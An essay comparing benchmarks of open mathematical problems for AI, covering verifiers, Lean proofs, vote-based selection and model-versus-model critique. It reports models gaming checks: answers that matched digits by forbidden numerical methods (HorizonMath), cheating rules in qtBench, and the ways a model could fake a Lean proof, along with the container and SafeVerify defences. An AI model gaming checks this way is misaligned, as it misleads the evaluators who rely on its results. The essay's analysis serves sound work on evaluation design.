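A more complicated kind of answer already exists for uniform entries. Kraus (2025), in *On the Real Roots and Real Eigenvalues*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Colorado, gives an integral formula for the probability that a matrix of any size has only real eigenvalues. Each entry can have its own range, so the formula covers entries between 0 and 1. The method uses the fact that any matrix with only real eigenvalues is a rotated version of a triangular one, with the eigenvalues along its diagonal.

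Whether Kraus answered the forum question depends on what the person asking wanted. "What is the probability?" explicitly asks only for the value, which an integral can give exactly. But the definition of probability already supplies an integral, the volume of the part of an *n*²-dimensional cube in which all the eigenvalues are real. A satisfying answer must therefore be simpler than that, and the question doesn't specify how much simpler. One expert could accept Kraus's formula while another required something like Edelman's. UQ lists the question as unsolved, which is right only by the stricter standard.

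The question does better on objectivity. Anyone can test a proposed formula for small matrices by generating a few million at random and counting how many have only real eigenvalues. The test would expose many wrong answers, although it becomes impractical for larger matrices if the probability shrinks as quickly as it does with normally distributed entries.

Other UQ questions are less objective. One gives an integral whose value is known and asks whether "more standard techniques" could produce it. A UQ author judged a model's solution correct, but was unsure whether its method was standard enough for the person who asked.

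The mathematical literature also gives good evidence that the random-matrix question is hard. *Complex Random Matrices have no Real Eigenvalues* (2016) explains that the proofs of the exact results on real eigenvalues work only for normal entries. Terence Tao and Van Vu had extended one result to entries that closely resemble normal ones, but "almost nothing" was understood beyond that. Reading the literature gives much stronger evidence than a model's estimate, such as o4-mini's ratings, but doing so for 7,685 questions would take a great deal of expert time.

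### How votes chose most of the final set

Nie and colleagues report that human reviewers reduced the 7,685 questions to 500 in the last stage. The reviewers saw each question with its votes, its views, and answers from o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If all three answers were clearly wrong, the reviewers could take this as a sign that the question was hard.

However, an appendix to the paper shows that Nie and colleagues chose most of the questions by votes. They took the 200 highest-voted remaining questions from MathOverflow, a site for research mathematicians, and the top 90 from Mathematics, 40 from Theoretical Computer Science, 35 from Science Fiction & Fantasy and 5 from Cryptography. They also took questions with at least 10 votes from four more sites: 18 from Stack Overflow, 12 from Computer Science, 8 from Mathematica and 6 from Physics. These 414 questions make up about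 83% of the benchmark.

Reviewers picked most of the others individually, including 18 more from Mathematics and 5 from History. The random-matrix question did not need a reviewer's support because it has the fifth-most votes in the benchmark, according to UQ's *About Unsolved Questions*.

Nie and colleagues defend this approach by arguing that the large sites are heavily moderated, so their most popular unanswered questions are very likely to have the properties the researchers want. This is reasonable for clarity, since thousands of readers have had the chance to complain about a vague question or suggest an edit. Popularity is also evidence that people want to know the answer.

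Votes are weaker evidence of difficulty. People vote for questions they find interesting, and an interesting question may not be hard. The most popular question in UQ, with 873 votes, asks for a new proof of a known theorem in algebra that does not use prime ideals, the usual tool. The votes show that many people want such a proof, but not whether it is difficult or even possible to find. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their budget for human review was modest, and that more review might have let them rely less on votes and views.

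A model's overall score on UQ depends mostly on mathematics, because 349 of the 500 questions (70%) come from the sites MathOverflow, Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science. Only 35 of the 80 sites have any questions in the final set. UQ is realistic in that people really asked its questions, but its mix of subjects is very different from what people usually ask a chatbot. Nie and colleagues do not claim that it represents unsolved questions in general.

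The researchers also chose a smaller "diamond" set of 25 questions that they consider especially good. A question from Mathematics needed at least 2,000 views and 75 votes to qualify, and one from MathOverflow at least 50 votes. People then reviewed the candidates again to catch problems the filters had missed. The set has nine questions from Mathematics, seven from Theoretical Computer Science, six from MathOverflow, and one each from Physics, Puzzling, and Science Fiction & Fantasy.

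UQ's diamond subset is named after GPQA Diamond, which relied on specialists agreeing with the answer key. Open questions have no answer key, so UQ used popularity and an extra review instead. The diamond questions have probably had more scrutiny than the rest, but their popularity does not show that they have answers. There are also only 25 of them, so each solved question changes a model's score on the subset by four percentage points.

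## The case for open problems whose solutions a computer can check

A benchmark of open problems is easiest to mark if a computer can check any proposed solution, however hard the solution was to find. First Proof needed 30 specialists to referee 39 solutions, and UQ still needs human experts to confirm the answers that its programs accept. A *verifier*, a program that checks a solution by calculation or formal proof, can mark thousands of attempts at little cost. Its result is also unaffected by a confident tone, which can mislead a model acting as judge.

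In *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) say a problem has a generator-verifier gap when its solution is hard to find but easy to check. They built the HorizonMath benchmark around this gap. They consider UQ a less reliable measure of progress because its questions can be ambiguous and its graders brittle.

A fixed set of checkable problems also shows how often AI systems fail. In 2026 AI systems solved many open problems, but the companies that ran them disclosed little about their unsuccessful attempts. Drawing on a lecture by Terence Tao, Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* lists what such announcements usually leave out, including which problems the system failed to solve, how much the attempts cost and how far mathematicians steered it. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer,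 2026), OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 problems and released results on 372 of them in October 2026, but published the prompts for only ten. If a benchmark's builders choose the problems in advance and give every model the same budget, the results include failures as well as successes. The problem set then provides what Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls a "denominator" for AI's successes.

Builders can ask for an object, such as a grid of numbers, and have a program test whether it has the required properties. They can also state a conjecture in Lean and ask for a proof or disproof that Lean accepts. Epoch AI has built benchmarks of both kinds, and its researchers have published arguments for each.

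### Asking for an object

One problem in Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems asks for a Hadamard matrix with 668 rows. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. The rows (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1) form a 4 × 4 example. Mathematicians conjecture that a Hadamard matrix exists for every size divisible by four, and 668 was the smallest of these sizes for which nobody had found one.

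A verifier for this problem only has to confirm that the submitted grid has 668 rows and 668 columns, that every entry is 1 or −1, and that each of the 222,778 pairs of rows agrees in exactly 334 positions. An ordinary computer can make the roughly 149 million comparisons this takes in seconds. Trying every possible grid is infeasible, because there are 2⁴⁴⁶²²⁴ of them, a number with more than 134,000 digits.

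Epoch AI released a pilot set of 14 problems in January 2026 and the full benchmark of 50 in July. Working mathematicians proposed the problems, and an editorial board of three mathematicians, Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik, rejected any they thought too minor. For the pilot, contributors guessed how long the best-placed mathematician would need, working full time, to have an even chance of solving each problem. The shortest guess was one to four weeks and the longest was three to ten years, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, although many contributors warned that their guesses might be no better than noise.

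Each problem has its own verifier, and some are much more complicated than the one for Hadamard matrices. One problem is to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose Galois group is M23. The Galois group of a polynomial is the set of rearrangements of its roots that preserve every algebraic relation between them, and M23 is a particular set of about ten million rearrangements of 23 objects. Specialised software can compute the Galois group of a given polynomial, but no known search method could find a suitable one.

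Other problems require a construction that works for every whole number, which no program can test completely. For these, Epoch AI asks for an algorithm and runs it on a set of large numbers for which nobody knows a construction and a search would take too long. An algorithm that succeeds on all of them probably works in general, but it could still fail on a number outside the set. Similarly, a program that factored certain very large integers within a strict time limit would be strong evidence of a mathematical breakthrough, but it wouldn't prove a general theorem. Epoch AI accepts such evidence because doing so lets it include many more problems in the benchmark. Its staff test the verifiers on solved variants of the problems.

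Epoch AI runs each new leading model four times on every problem, with web search, a command line, Python and up to a million tokens of output per attempt. Once somebody solves a problem, Epoch AI removes it from the benchmark, because later models could look up the solution. A model released in December therefore faces a different set of problems from one released in August, so the benchmark is poor at ranking models and Epoch AI reports no percentage scores. The benchmark is meant to show whether any AI system can solve problems of a given importance.

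### Who solved the FrontierMath problems

The first problem that an AI model solved was a conjecture from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had tried several times to prove it. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price obtained the solution from the model, and Brian planned to write it up for publication. Epoch AI later removed the problem from the benchmark because it decided the problem had never been notable enough.

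Two harder problems were solved in August 2026. A researcher at Anthropic reported a Hadamard matrix with 668 rows and credited three people and the company's model Claude. Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by AI, but said it would change this if the team's later reports showed that people had contributed significantly to the main mathematical ideas. A team led by Huang solved the M23 problem, also with help from AI. Epoch AI credited this solution to humans because it required clear evidence that the core ideas came from AI before crediting AI. One member of the team had said it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI contributions.

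By mid-September, people had solved several problems by closely directing an AI system, and probably would not have succeeded without it. Epoch AI introduced the label "human + AI" for these cases and applied it to several of them. Its change log up to 16 September does not list them all. Of the 50 problems in the July set, the log lists only the Hadamard matrix as solved by AI.

These disputes over credit show a weakness of checking only the final object. Checking a Hadamard matrix can establish that it is correct, but not who found it or how. Epoch AI had warned in January that a company might solve a problem by running a huge search on a supercomputer, with less mathematical insight than the benchmark was meant to measure. Controlled runs avoid much of this uncertainty because the benchmark's builder knows what help and how much computing the model had, but the Hadamard and M23 solutions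 came from outside such runs.

### Improving records and matching digits

HorizonMath is a public benchmark of 113 problems. Ten have known solutions and serve to calibrate the test, and the other 103 are open. Wang and colleagues used AI agents with web search to compile a long list of candidates from the research literature, which experts then narrowed. This cost much less than asking mathematicians to write problems and verifiers from scratch. Anyone can run HorizonMath's verifiers, whereas Epoch AI sells access to its verifiers to help pay its contributors. OpenAI was the only buyer as of the July launch.

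Solving some HorizonMath problems requires finding an object that nobody has found. One problem requires three Latin squares of order 10, which are ten-by-ten grids with each digit from 0 to 9 appearing once in every row and column. The squares must also be orthogonal, meaning that when any two are overlaid, every possible pair of digits appears in exactly one cell. Nobody knows whether three such squares exist.

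Other problems require an improvement on a published record. In one, a solver must write seven rows of six whole numbers, each row starting at 0 and increasing. Every pair of numbers in a row has a difference, and no difference may occur twice in the grid. The aim is to make the largest number in the grid as small as possible. The record is 112, so a model passes with 111 or less. Each row has 15 differences, which makes 105 in total, and a program can compare them almost instantly. Because the differences must be 105 different positive whole numbers, the largest is at least 105, so no solution can beat the record by more than seven.

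Most of the problems ask for a *closed form*, an exact formula for a quantity that mathematicians can so far only calculate approximately. For example, an integral from a 2024 physics paper has a value of about 1.77425, but the paper gives no formula for it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro proposed

Γ(1/4)² / (8√π) + Γ(3/4)² / √π,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The verifier calculates both the integral and the formula and accepts the formula if they agree to 20 decimal digits, or to as many digits as are available if there are fewer. In this case they agreed to 140. Agreement to 20 digits is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but it isn't a proof, and Wang and colleagues treat such formulas as strong conjectures. For this integral they also give a derivation.

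A verifier that compares only digits would accept code that calculates the integral numerically instead of giving a formula. Wang and colleagues therefore forbid numerical integration, infinite series and hard-coded values, and they use a language model to reject answers that break these rules. The prompts also show at most five significant figures, to make it harder to fit a formula to the value. This precaution is weak against a model that can run code, because the prompt for this problem includes the integral and the model can calculate more digits itself.

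Without the check for forbidden methods, two models would have appeared to solve more than a third of the benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's coding tool Codex, produced 50 answers that matched numerically but broke the rules, and GPT-5.4 Pro produced 43. Marking closed forms therefore still depends on a language model's judgement, and Wang and colleagues admit that it may miss a subtle loophole or reject an unusual but legitimate formula.

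GPT-5.6 Sol, at its maximum setting, scored highest, solving 13 of the 113 problems (11.5%). Seven of these were calibration problems, so it solved six of the 103 open ones, just under 6%. GPT-5.4 Pro had already solved three of the six. Experts verified all six solutions. Two improve published bounds, and four are closed forms, including two for properties of antennas. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the four models with downloadable weights solved none of the open problems.

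### Asking for a formal proof

Most open problems are about whether a general statement is true, and no single object can settle that. Finding a Hadamard matrix with 668 rows would show that one exists at that size, but a proof of the Hadamard conjecture would have to show that one exists for every multiple of four. A benchmark that requires proofs in Lean can include the general conjecture.

*Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest collection of suitable statements, which Google DeepMind maintains with contributions from outside mathematicians. It has 7,559 statements written in Lean, of which 1,642 are open conjectures. Another 2,923 are research results already proved on paper, and the remaining 2,994 are simpler statements, many of which test whether the definitions behave as expected. The open conjectures come from sources such as Paul Erdős's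 problems, Wikipedia and MathOverflow.

Each open conjecture has the word "sorry", which Lean uses to mark a gap, in place of a proof. A solver replaces it with a proof, and Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks each logical step, accepts or rejects the result. The proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms. If the problem asks for a value, such as the smallest number with some property, the solver must supply the value and prove that it is right.

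It helps to have a formal statement of the problem before anyone announces a proof. Otherwise the people who claim a result might write the statement themselves and make it too easy, by accident or on purpose. Several major results in 2026 used statements that were already in the collection. One was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a map defined by polynomials can be reversed. OpenAI also used the collection's statement of the Navier–Stokes problem, with only technical changes, for its proof that a fluid driven by an outside force can develop infinite speeds.

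Leech and colleagues report that 42% of OpenAI's 372 October results came with a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had confirmed by 10 October that the formal statements matched the original problems.

The collection changes as people add, solve and correct problems, so Firsching and colleagues also provide fixed sets of 100 statements for comparing systems. In their first runs on one set of open conjectures, with modest budgets, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two DeepMind proof systems solved none of them. People and AI systems later settled some, and the maintainers have since reclassified 17 of the 100 as solved. Thirteen of these have formal proofs, one followed from a related result, and three turned out to have been settled in earlier literature.

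### How OEIS Open checks that a model proved the right theorem

A model may find a way to pass a check without proving the conjecture. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) describes a benchmark that guards against this. Its 492 conjectures come from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a reference work on sequences such as the primes. A team led by Tsoukalas started with 2,649 open conjectures, asked Google's Gemini to choose 500 that were interesting but not famous, and used a Gemini-based agent to write them in Lean. Eight of the 500 were dropped for technical reasons.

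One of the conjectures, which Aspen Meissner proposed in 2025, is about the remainders when the square of each whole number from 1 to *n* is divided by *n*. The conjecture is that these remainders never add up to more than (*n*² − 1)/2, rounded down. For *n* = 5, the squares are 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, and their remainders are 1, 4, 4, 1 and 0, which add up to 10. The limit is 12. Claude Fable 5 proved the conjecture for every *n*, at a cost of $86.

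A model could cheat on such a problem in several ways. It could prove an easier theorem and give it the conjecture's name. It could change the definition of "remainder" so that the conjecture became trivial, or add an axiom asserting that the conjecture is true. Since it can run any command on its own computer, it could also alter Lean to accept a false proof.

Adamczewski's checking process has three stages, each run in a separate container (an isolated computing environment) with no internet access.

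1. The model works in its own container, where it can use Lean, Python and other mathematical software. Only the text of its finished proof leaves this container, so tampering with the software there achieves nothing.
2. A container with a clean copy of Lean compiles the proof. Lean code can run other programs while it compiles, and the separate container keeps those programs away from the final verdict.
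3. A scoring container compiles the benchmark's own copy of the conjecture and compares it with the submission, using a program called SafeVerify.

SafeVerify requires the submitted theorem to have the same name and formal statement as the original. Every definition must also match, and the model may fill in only the gaps marked "sorry". SafeVerify then checks which axioms the proof uses and allows only the standard three, which rules out invented axioms and leftover gaps. Finally, it runs the whole submission through a fresh copy of the kernel, because Lean has features that can insert a result without the kernel checking it.

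If the kernel, SafeVerify and the isolation of the containers work correctly, a submission that passes shows that the model proved the formal statement. Adamczewski tested part of this assumption by rechecking Claude Opus 4.8's submissions with Comparator, a similar program from the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator rejected solutions to five conjectures whose formal statements had an unusual defect, and accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of computing resources. The number of solved conjectures fell from 147 to 144, a change of less than one percentage point in the score.

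### What general-purpose models achieved on OEIS Open

Adamczewski gave each model one attempt at each of the 492 conjectures, with a spending limit of $50 per attempt. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 30% of them, GPT-5.5 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. Tsoukalas and colleagues had earlier settled 44 of them, or 9%, with AlphaProof Nexus, a system designed for formal proofs.

AlphaProof Nexus is much more elaborate than the agent Adamczewski used. It keeps a population of partial proofs, has models modify the promising ones, and passes individual steps to a specialised proof-search program. Adamczewski's agent has a command line, a text editor and a tool that reports how much of its budget remains. He suggests that designers may get better results by supplying a few basic tools than by planning the model's search in advance.

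The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the simple design, because the simple agent also used newer models. AlphaProof Nexus relied mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out two to three months before GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Running Gemini 3.1 Pro in the simple agent would show how much of the improvement came from the models. Adamczewski's other experiments do support his view, since neither a library of 476,000 mathematics papers nor a more complex agent that could delegate work to copies of itself improved the results.

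He raised the limit to $200 per attempt for a random subset of 100 conjectures. Scores ranged from 29% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 44% for Claude Fable 5, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 43%. Across the runs, a tenfold increase in spending raised the share of solved conjectures by roughly ten percentage points, with no clear sign of levelling off. Readers therefore need to know the budget to interpret a score on this benchmark.

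Successful attempts on the full set cost an average of $6 to $10, depending on the model, but this excludes failed attempts. If Claude Opus 4.8 spent the full $50 on each of its 345 failures, its total cost was about $127 per conjecture settled. That is still cheap for a new theorem, although most of these conjectures have probably received little attention from mathematicians.

### The argument over custom verifiers and Lean

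Adamczewski criticizes benchmarks that ask for mathematical objects, including HorizonMath and his own employer's FrontierMath: Open Problems, on four grounds. They exclude most of research mathematics. Passing the check may be only evidence of a solution, not proof. The results depend on code that people write separately to check each problem. If the requested object does not exist, the model cannot succeed.

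Epoch AI gave three main reasons for not using Lean in FrontierMath: Open Problems. Some problems are still hard to state in Lean. A Lean benchmark measures skill at writing formal proofs as well as mathematical ability. Lean is less mature than ordinary programming languages, and models might find and exploit its bugs.

Adamczewski has the better argument on the range of problems, as an Erdős problem from 1931 illustrates. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. In the set {3, 5, 6, 7}, for example, all 16 possible selections, including the empty one, have different sums. Erdős asked how small the largest number in such a set can be, and conjectured that for a set of *n* numbers it is always at least some fixed fraction of 2*ⁿ*. In the example, the largest number, 7, is 7/16 of 2⁴.

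No single set could disprove this conjecture, because however small its fraction, the true limit could be smaller still. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra disproved it in Lean by showing that the fraction can be arbitrarily close to zero. The proof does not establish how large the sets have to be, so a benchmark that required the model to produce them could not have accepted this solution. A custom verifier could check whether a set has a fraction below the best known, about 0.22, but finding such a set is a different and easier problem.

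However, Lean's wider range has not yet led to a much wider choice of subjects. Number theory and combinatorics make up over half of Formal Conjectures, and FrontierMath: Open Problems is also weighted towards them. A conjecture is easiest to state in Lean if Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already defines every concept it uses. Adamczewski chose integer sequences partly because their simple definitions reduce the risk of *misformalisation*, a formal statement that differs in meaning from the original problem.

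The criticism that passing a check falls short of proof applies to closed forms that match to 20 digits and algorithms that succeed on a sample of numbers, but not to every problem whose answer is an object. A set of 668 rows that passes the test is a complete proof that a Hadamard matrix of that size exists, and Lean could add only a check on the program that compared the rows.

Each problem needs a correct checking program if it uses a custom verifier, or a correct formal statement if it uses Lean. Epoch AI removed two problems in July 2026 because their verifiers could miss correct solutions, and Formal Conjectures has corrected 291 misformalisations. Lean's advantage is that all problems share one kernel, so a single improvement to it protects them all. Epoch AI's worry about bugs is reasonable, but its staff now expect Lean to accept a false proof only very rarely.

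The case for Lean is strongest when a conjecture might be false. Zhi-Wei Sun conjectured in 2015 that only 1, 4 and 6 can be written in exactly one way as a particular sum involving counts of primes, but a model disproved this by showing that 51,156 can too. OEIS Open counts a disproof as much as a proof. A verifier that only checks a submitted object cannot confirm that no suitable object exists, and Epoch AI thinks that 10% to 40% of its problems probably have no solution that their verifiers could accept.

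Epoch AI's strongest point is that writing a formal proof can be much harder than finding the argument. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model's solution took 18 pages in prose, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that nobody had added to Lean's library. A person can cite such a theorem in one sentence, while a model working in Lean has to prove it from scratch.

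Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, estimates that solving an open problem cost about $110 in computing on average, and formalising a solution about $940. These figures are rough because AI companies publish little about their costs, and they come from different groups of problems, nine for solving and 49 for formalising. If they are even approximately right, a model with a $50 or $200 limit could find a proof but run out of money while writing it in Lean.

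Results on statements that people have already proved also suggest that formalisation is a serious obstacle. Firsching and colleagues tested models on 100 such statements from Formal Conjectures. Half were solved research problems, and the rest were textbook results or simple checks. The best system, Claude Opus 5 with access to Lean, proved 68. Four statements were impossible to prove as written. The models may also have failed on some of the mathematics, since they did not necessarily see the known proofs. Even so, a model that fails to prove about a third of these statements will probably fail to solve some open problems for reasons other than a lack of ideas.

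Lean scores are therefore best read as a minimum. A model that passes has proved the theorem, unless the problem was misformalised, but a model that fails may still have found the right argument. Scores on closed-form problems may instead be too high, because a model can pass even if no one has shown that its formula is exact.

In September 2026 Epoch AI adopted Lean for a new benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose 68 of the 652 problems still open, all conjectures he considered especially interesting and difficult. Each of five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300. GPT-6 Astra settled two, or 3%, and the other four models settled none. Two of those four, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had each passed 40% on the OEIS Open subset, so the choice of problems affects scores at least as much as the method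 of checking.

Epoch AI made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different settings. These brought the total to five of the 68, including the 1931 problem, which had exceeded the cost limit in the main run at $405. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the main run. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that the scores may substantially underestimate the models' mathematical ability because of the need to formalise.

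### When neither kind of check is enough

In some fields a solution has to explain a pattern, and neither a test on examples nor a formal proof can show that it does. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues, 2026) presents qtBench, a benchmark built from 29 open problems of this kind.

A solved example shows the difficulty. Five paths run from the bottom-left to the top-right corner of a three-by-three grid, moving only up or right and never going below the diagonal. In algebra, these paths correspond to the polynomial 1 + 2*q* + *q*² + *q*³, and the task is to find a rule that gives each path a number so that one path gets 0, two get 1, one gets 2 and one gets 3. Counting the whole squares between each path and the diagonal gives these numbers, and the same rule works for grids of every size.

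A program could also list the five paths and assign them the numbers 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3 in order. It could do the same for each larger grid, given that grid's polynomial. This would always produce the right totals, and a Lean proof could confirm this, but it would not explain why the polynomial is related to the paths. Mathematicians can usually recognise such a trick by reading the rule, but the experts Cainelli and colleagues consulted had no formal definition that would distinguish it from a real solution.

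Cainelli and colleagues therefore treat their verifier as a first filter. It limits the length of the submitted program, so that a model can't store all the answers in it, and tests the rule on many objects in a shuffled order. A language model then judges whether the rule is natural, and an expert has to review anything that passes. In two hours per problem, GPT-6 Astra produced nothing that passed both the verifier and the judge. OpenAI's internal models proposed solutions to 21 problems. Cainelli and colleagues consider ten of them genuine and found that at least four relied on some form of cheating. They haven't yet assessed one of the most important, a proposed explanation for a symmetry, of a kind that mathematicians have sought for decades.

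## The case for letting models write the questions and challenge each other's answers

A reviewer who can't judge a whole solution may still be able to check one alleged mistake in it. Confirming every step of a fifty-page proof could take months, but a reviewer who is told that line 12 divides by zero only has to look at line 12. Marro and colleagues use this difference in a method called Critique-Resilient Benchmarking. In their main experiment, the models made 1,897 attempts at one another's questions, and people ruled on 61 claims of error.

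The method is meant for the post-comprehension regime, when people can no longer reliably write questions for the best models or mark their answers. A problem can look hard because it is underspecified or impossible, and Marro and colleagues argue that ruling this out takes almost as much work as solving the problem. Mathematicians had not clearly reached that regime by 2026. *Soohak* (2026) presents 439 new problems by 64 mathematicians, and the best model in its tests, Gemini 3 Pro, scored only 30.4% on the harder subset. But newer AI systems then solved, between them, all ten problems in First Proof's third batch, so people may not be able to write hard enough problems for long.

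### From a question to a verdict

The method has five steps.

1. A model receives an area of mathematics and writes a question with a full answer. It checks and revises its own work in up to five rounds.
2. Every other model looks for faults in the question and the answer. The question enters the benchmark only if no claim against either one succeeds.
3. Each of the other models tries to answer the question. A model that gives no answer loses.
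4. The model that wrote the question either accepts each answer, in which case the answer wins, or claims that it has a specific fault.
5. The two models debate the claim for up to five turns each, and the remaining models vote on it. A unanimous verdict stands, and any other vote sends the claim to a person.

Critics can make three kinds of claim.

| Claim | What the critic must show | Effect on another model's answer if the claim succeeds |
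|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | A specific error, such as a counterexample to one of the steps | The answer loses |
| Ill-posed | A fault in the question, such as a missing definition or two readings with different answers | The question leaves the benchmark and nobody wins |
| Obscure | A gap that prevents checking, such as an undefined symbol or a major step without a reason | The answer loses |

A correct answer can therefore lose because it is too hard to follow. This is reasonable if people have to check the disputes, since a model could otherwise protect a wrong answer by making it unreadable.

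One dispute concerned a question about operators, which generalise matrices to infinitely many dimensions. The answer gave the right condition for a sum to converge, but called the resulting quantity the "trace norm" when it is the Hilbert–Schmidt norm. The critic pointed this out and the answering model conceded. Five of the six judges upheld the critic's claim. The sixth, GPT-3.5, voted against it, although its written explanation agreed that the criticism was valid. Because the vote was split, the claim went to a person, who could settle it by looking up the definitions of the two norms.

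Marro and colleagues call an answer critique-resilient if no critic proves a fault in it within a fixed budget. Like Nie and colleagues' validators for UQ, this test can rule an answer out but can't establish that it is right. It also works only in fields where a wrong answer usually contains an error that someone can point to and check.

### Working out difficulty from the results

Nobody rates the questions in advance. Marro and colleagues estimate the difficulty of each question and the strength of each model together, using the formula

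Pr(success) = σ(β − θ), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)).

Here β is the strength of the answering model and θ is the difficulty of the question. On a question of difficulty 1, a model of strength 3 succeeds with probability σ(2), or about 88%, while a model of strength −1 succeeds with probability σ(−2), or about 12%.

Only the results are known, so a program looks for the strengths and difficulties that best fit them, with a penalty for extreme values. Surprising results affect the estimates most. A failure by the stronger model in the example pushes the estimated difficulty up about seven times as strongly as a failure by the weaker model would (0.88 against 0.12).

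Other builders have relied on judgements of difficulty made before anyone solved the question, such as o4-mini's ratings for UQ and the contributors' time estimates for FrontierMath: Open Problems. Inferring difficulty from results avoids such guesses, but it requires models to have tried the question first, and it measures how hard the question is for those models. All of them could find a question easy that most mathematicians couldn't solve.

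The results also can't show whether an answer survived because the question was easy or because the model that wrote the question missed an error. Marro and colleagues therefore give each model a single "benchmarker" score for both writing questions and finding errors. A question's difficulty is the score of the model that wrote it plus an adjustment for that question. They arbitrarily set the typical size of this adjustment to 1 and estimate the typical spread between models' benchmarker scores at about 5.8, so a question's inferred difficulty depends heavily on which model wrote it.

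### What happened with eight models

Marro and colleagues tested four strong models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Opus and DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale) and four weaker ones (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Phi-4 and Llama 4 Maverick). Each model had to write one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, 352 in total, with up to five attempts per question.

Of the 352 questions, 271 entered the benchmark and 81 (23%) did not. All 81 came from the weaker models, and only 8 of GPT-3.5's 44 questions were acceptable. The 23% understates how often the models wrote faulty questions, because a later attempt could replace a failed one.

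The questions were easy for the strong models. One of Claude 4.5 Opus's questions asks for the singular points and the genus of the curve *y*³ = *x*⁵ − *x*⁴, which is a standard exercise in algebraic geometry. Marro and colleagues later used a stronger model, GPT-5.4, in place of an answer key. It marked 97% to 99% of the strong models' answers as correct, compared with 16% to 45% for the weaker models. The experiment therefore did not test the method on questions beyond human understanding. A question that no person has answered could enter such a benchmark only if the model that wrote it had an answer that survived criticism.

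Stronger models may write harder questions. In *MathDuels*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write problems for one another and estimated difficulty with the same σ formula. Of the problems by the two newest models, 27.6% were too hard for at least one of the three previous best solvers, compared with 8.0% of the other models' problems. However, 39% of the valid problems were solved by every model, so they did not help distinguish the models.

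In Marro and colleagues' experiment, scores fitted to four-fifths of the questions correctly predicted 92% of the results on the rest, compared with 65% for always predicting success. Changing the models' instructions had little effect on the rankings. The rankings also resembled those from three mathematics competitions, with average rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

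These correlations are less impressive than they look, because the two groups of models are so far apart. On AIME 2025, one of the competitions, the strong models scored 89% to 96% and the weaker ones 6% to 20%. A ranking that put the strong models above the weaker ones but ordered each group at random would have an average rank correlation of 0.76. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the method can tell a strong model from a weak one, but little evidence that it can rank the leading models, which saturated benchmarks fail to do.

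Marro and colleagues also replaced the human adjudicators with each of the eight models in turn. The rankings barely changed, even with GPT-3.5 as the adjudicator, and the rank correlations with the original order ranged from 0.98 to 1. On their website, they infer that human mathematicians could benchmark future models just as GPT-3.5 benchmarked GPT-5.2.

The test is too weak to support this because people had ruled on only 44 claims about other models' answers, or 2.3% of the 1,897 results. Even a poor adjudicator could not have changed the rankings much. The models also tended to agree with people on the individual claims, which is more direct evidence, but it comes from a small number of disputes over fairly easy mathematics.

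### Errors that the critics share

A wrong answer survives if the critics don't notice the error. When a question is being considered for admission, all seven other models would have to miss it. Later answers face a weaker test, because only the model that wrote the question criticises them. When GPT-5.2 answered GPT-3.5's questions, for example, GPT-3.5 was the only critic. Using more critics would probably help. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), agreement among several models identified correct answers better than a single verifier model did on all seven benchmarks.

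Extra critics help less if they make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false statement. If the models do so with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the probability that both do is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose two models each accept 10% of false statements. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false statement 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' written verdicts, both would accept it 3.25% of the time. Choosing models from different families did not reliably reduce how often both accepted a false statement. When the researchers read the verdicts from the models' internal activity, the shared acceptance rate was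 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them by one method, and 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them by another.

Large groups of models can also fail together more often than the correlations between pairs of models predict. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), about 2.5 times the predicted rate. However, this result rests on few problems, and some of the failures could reflect mistakes in the answer key.

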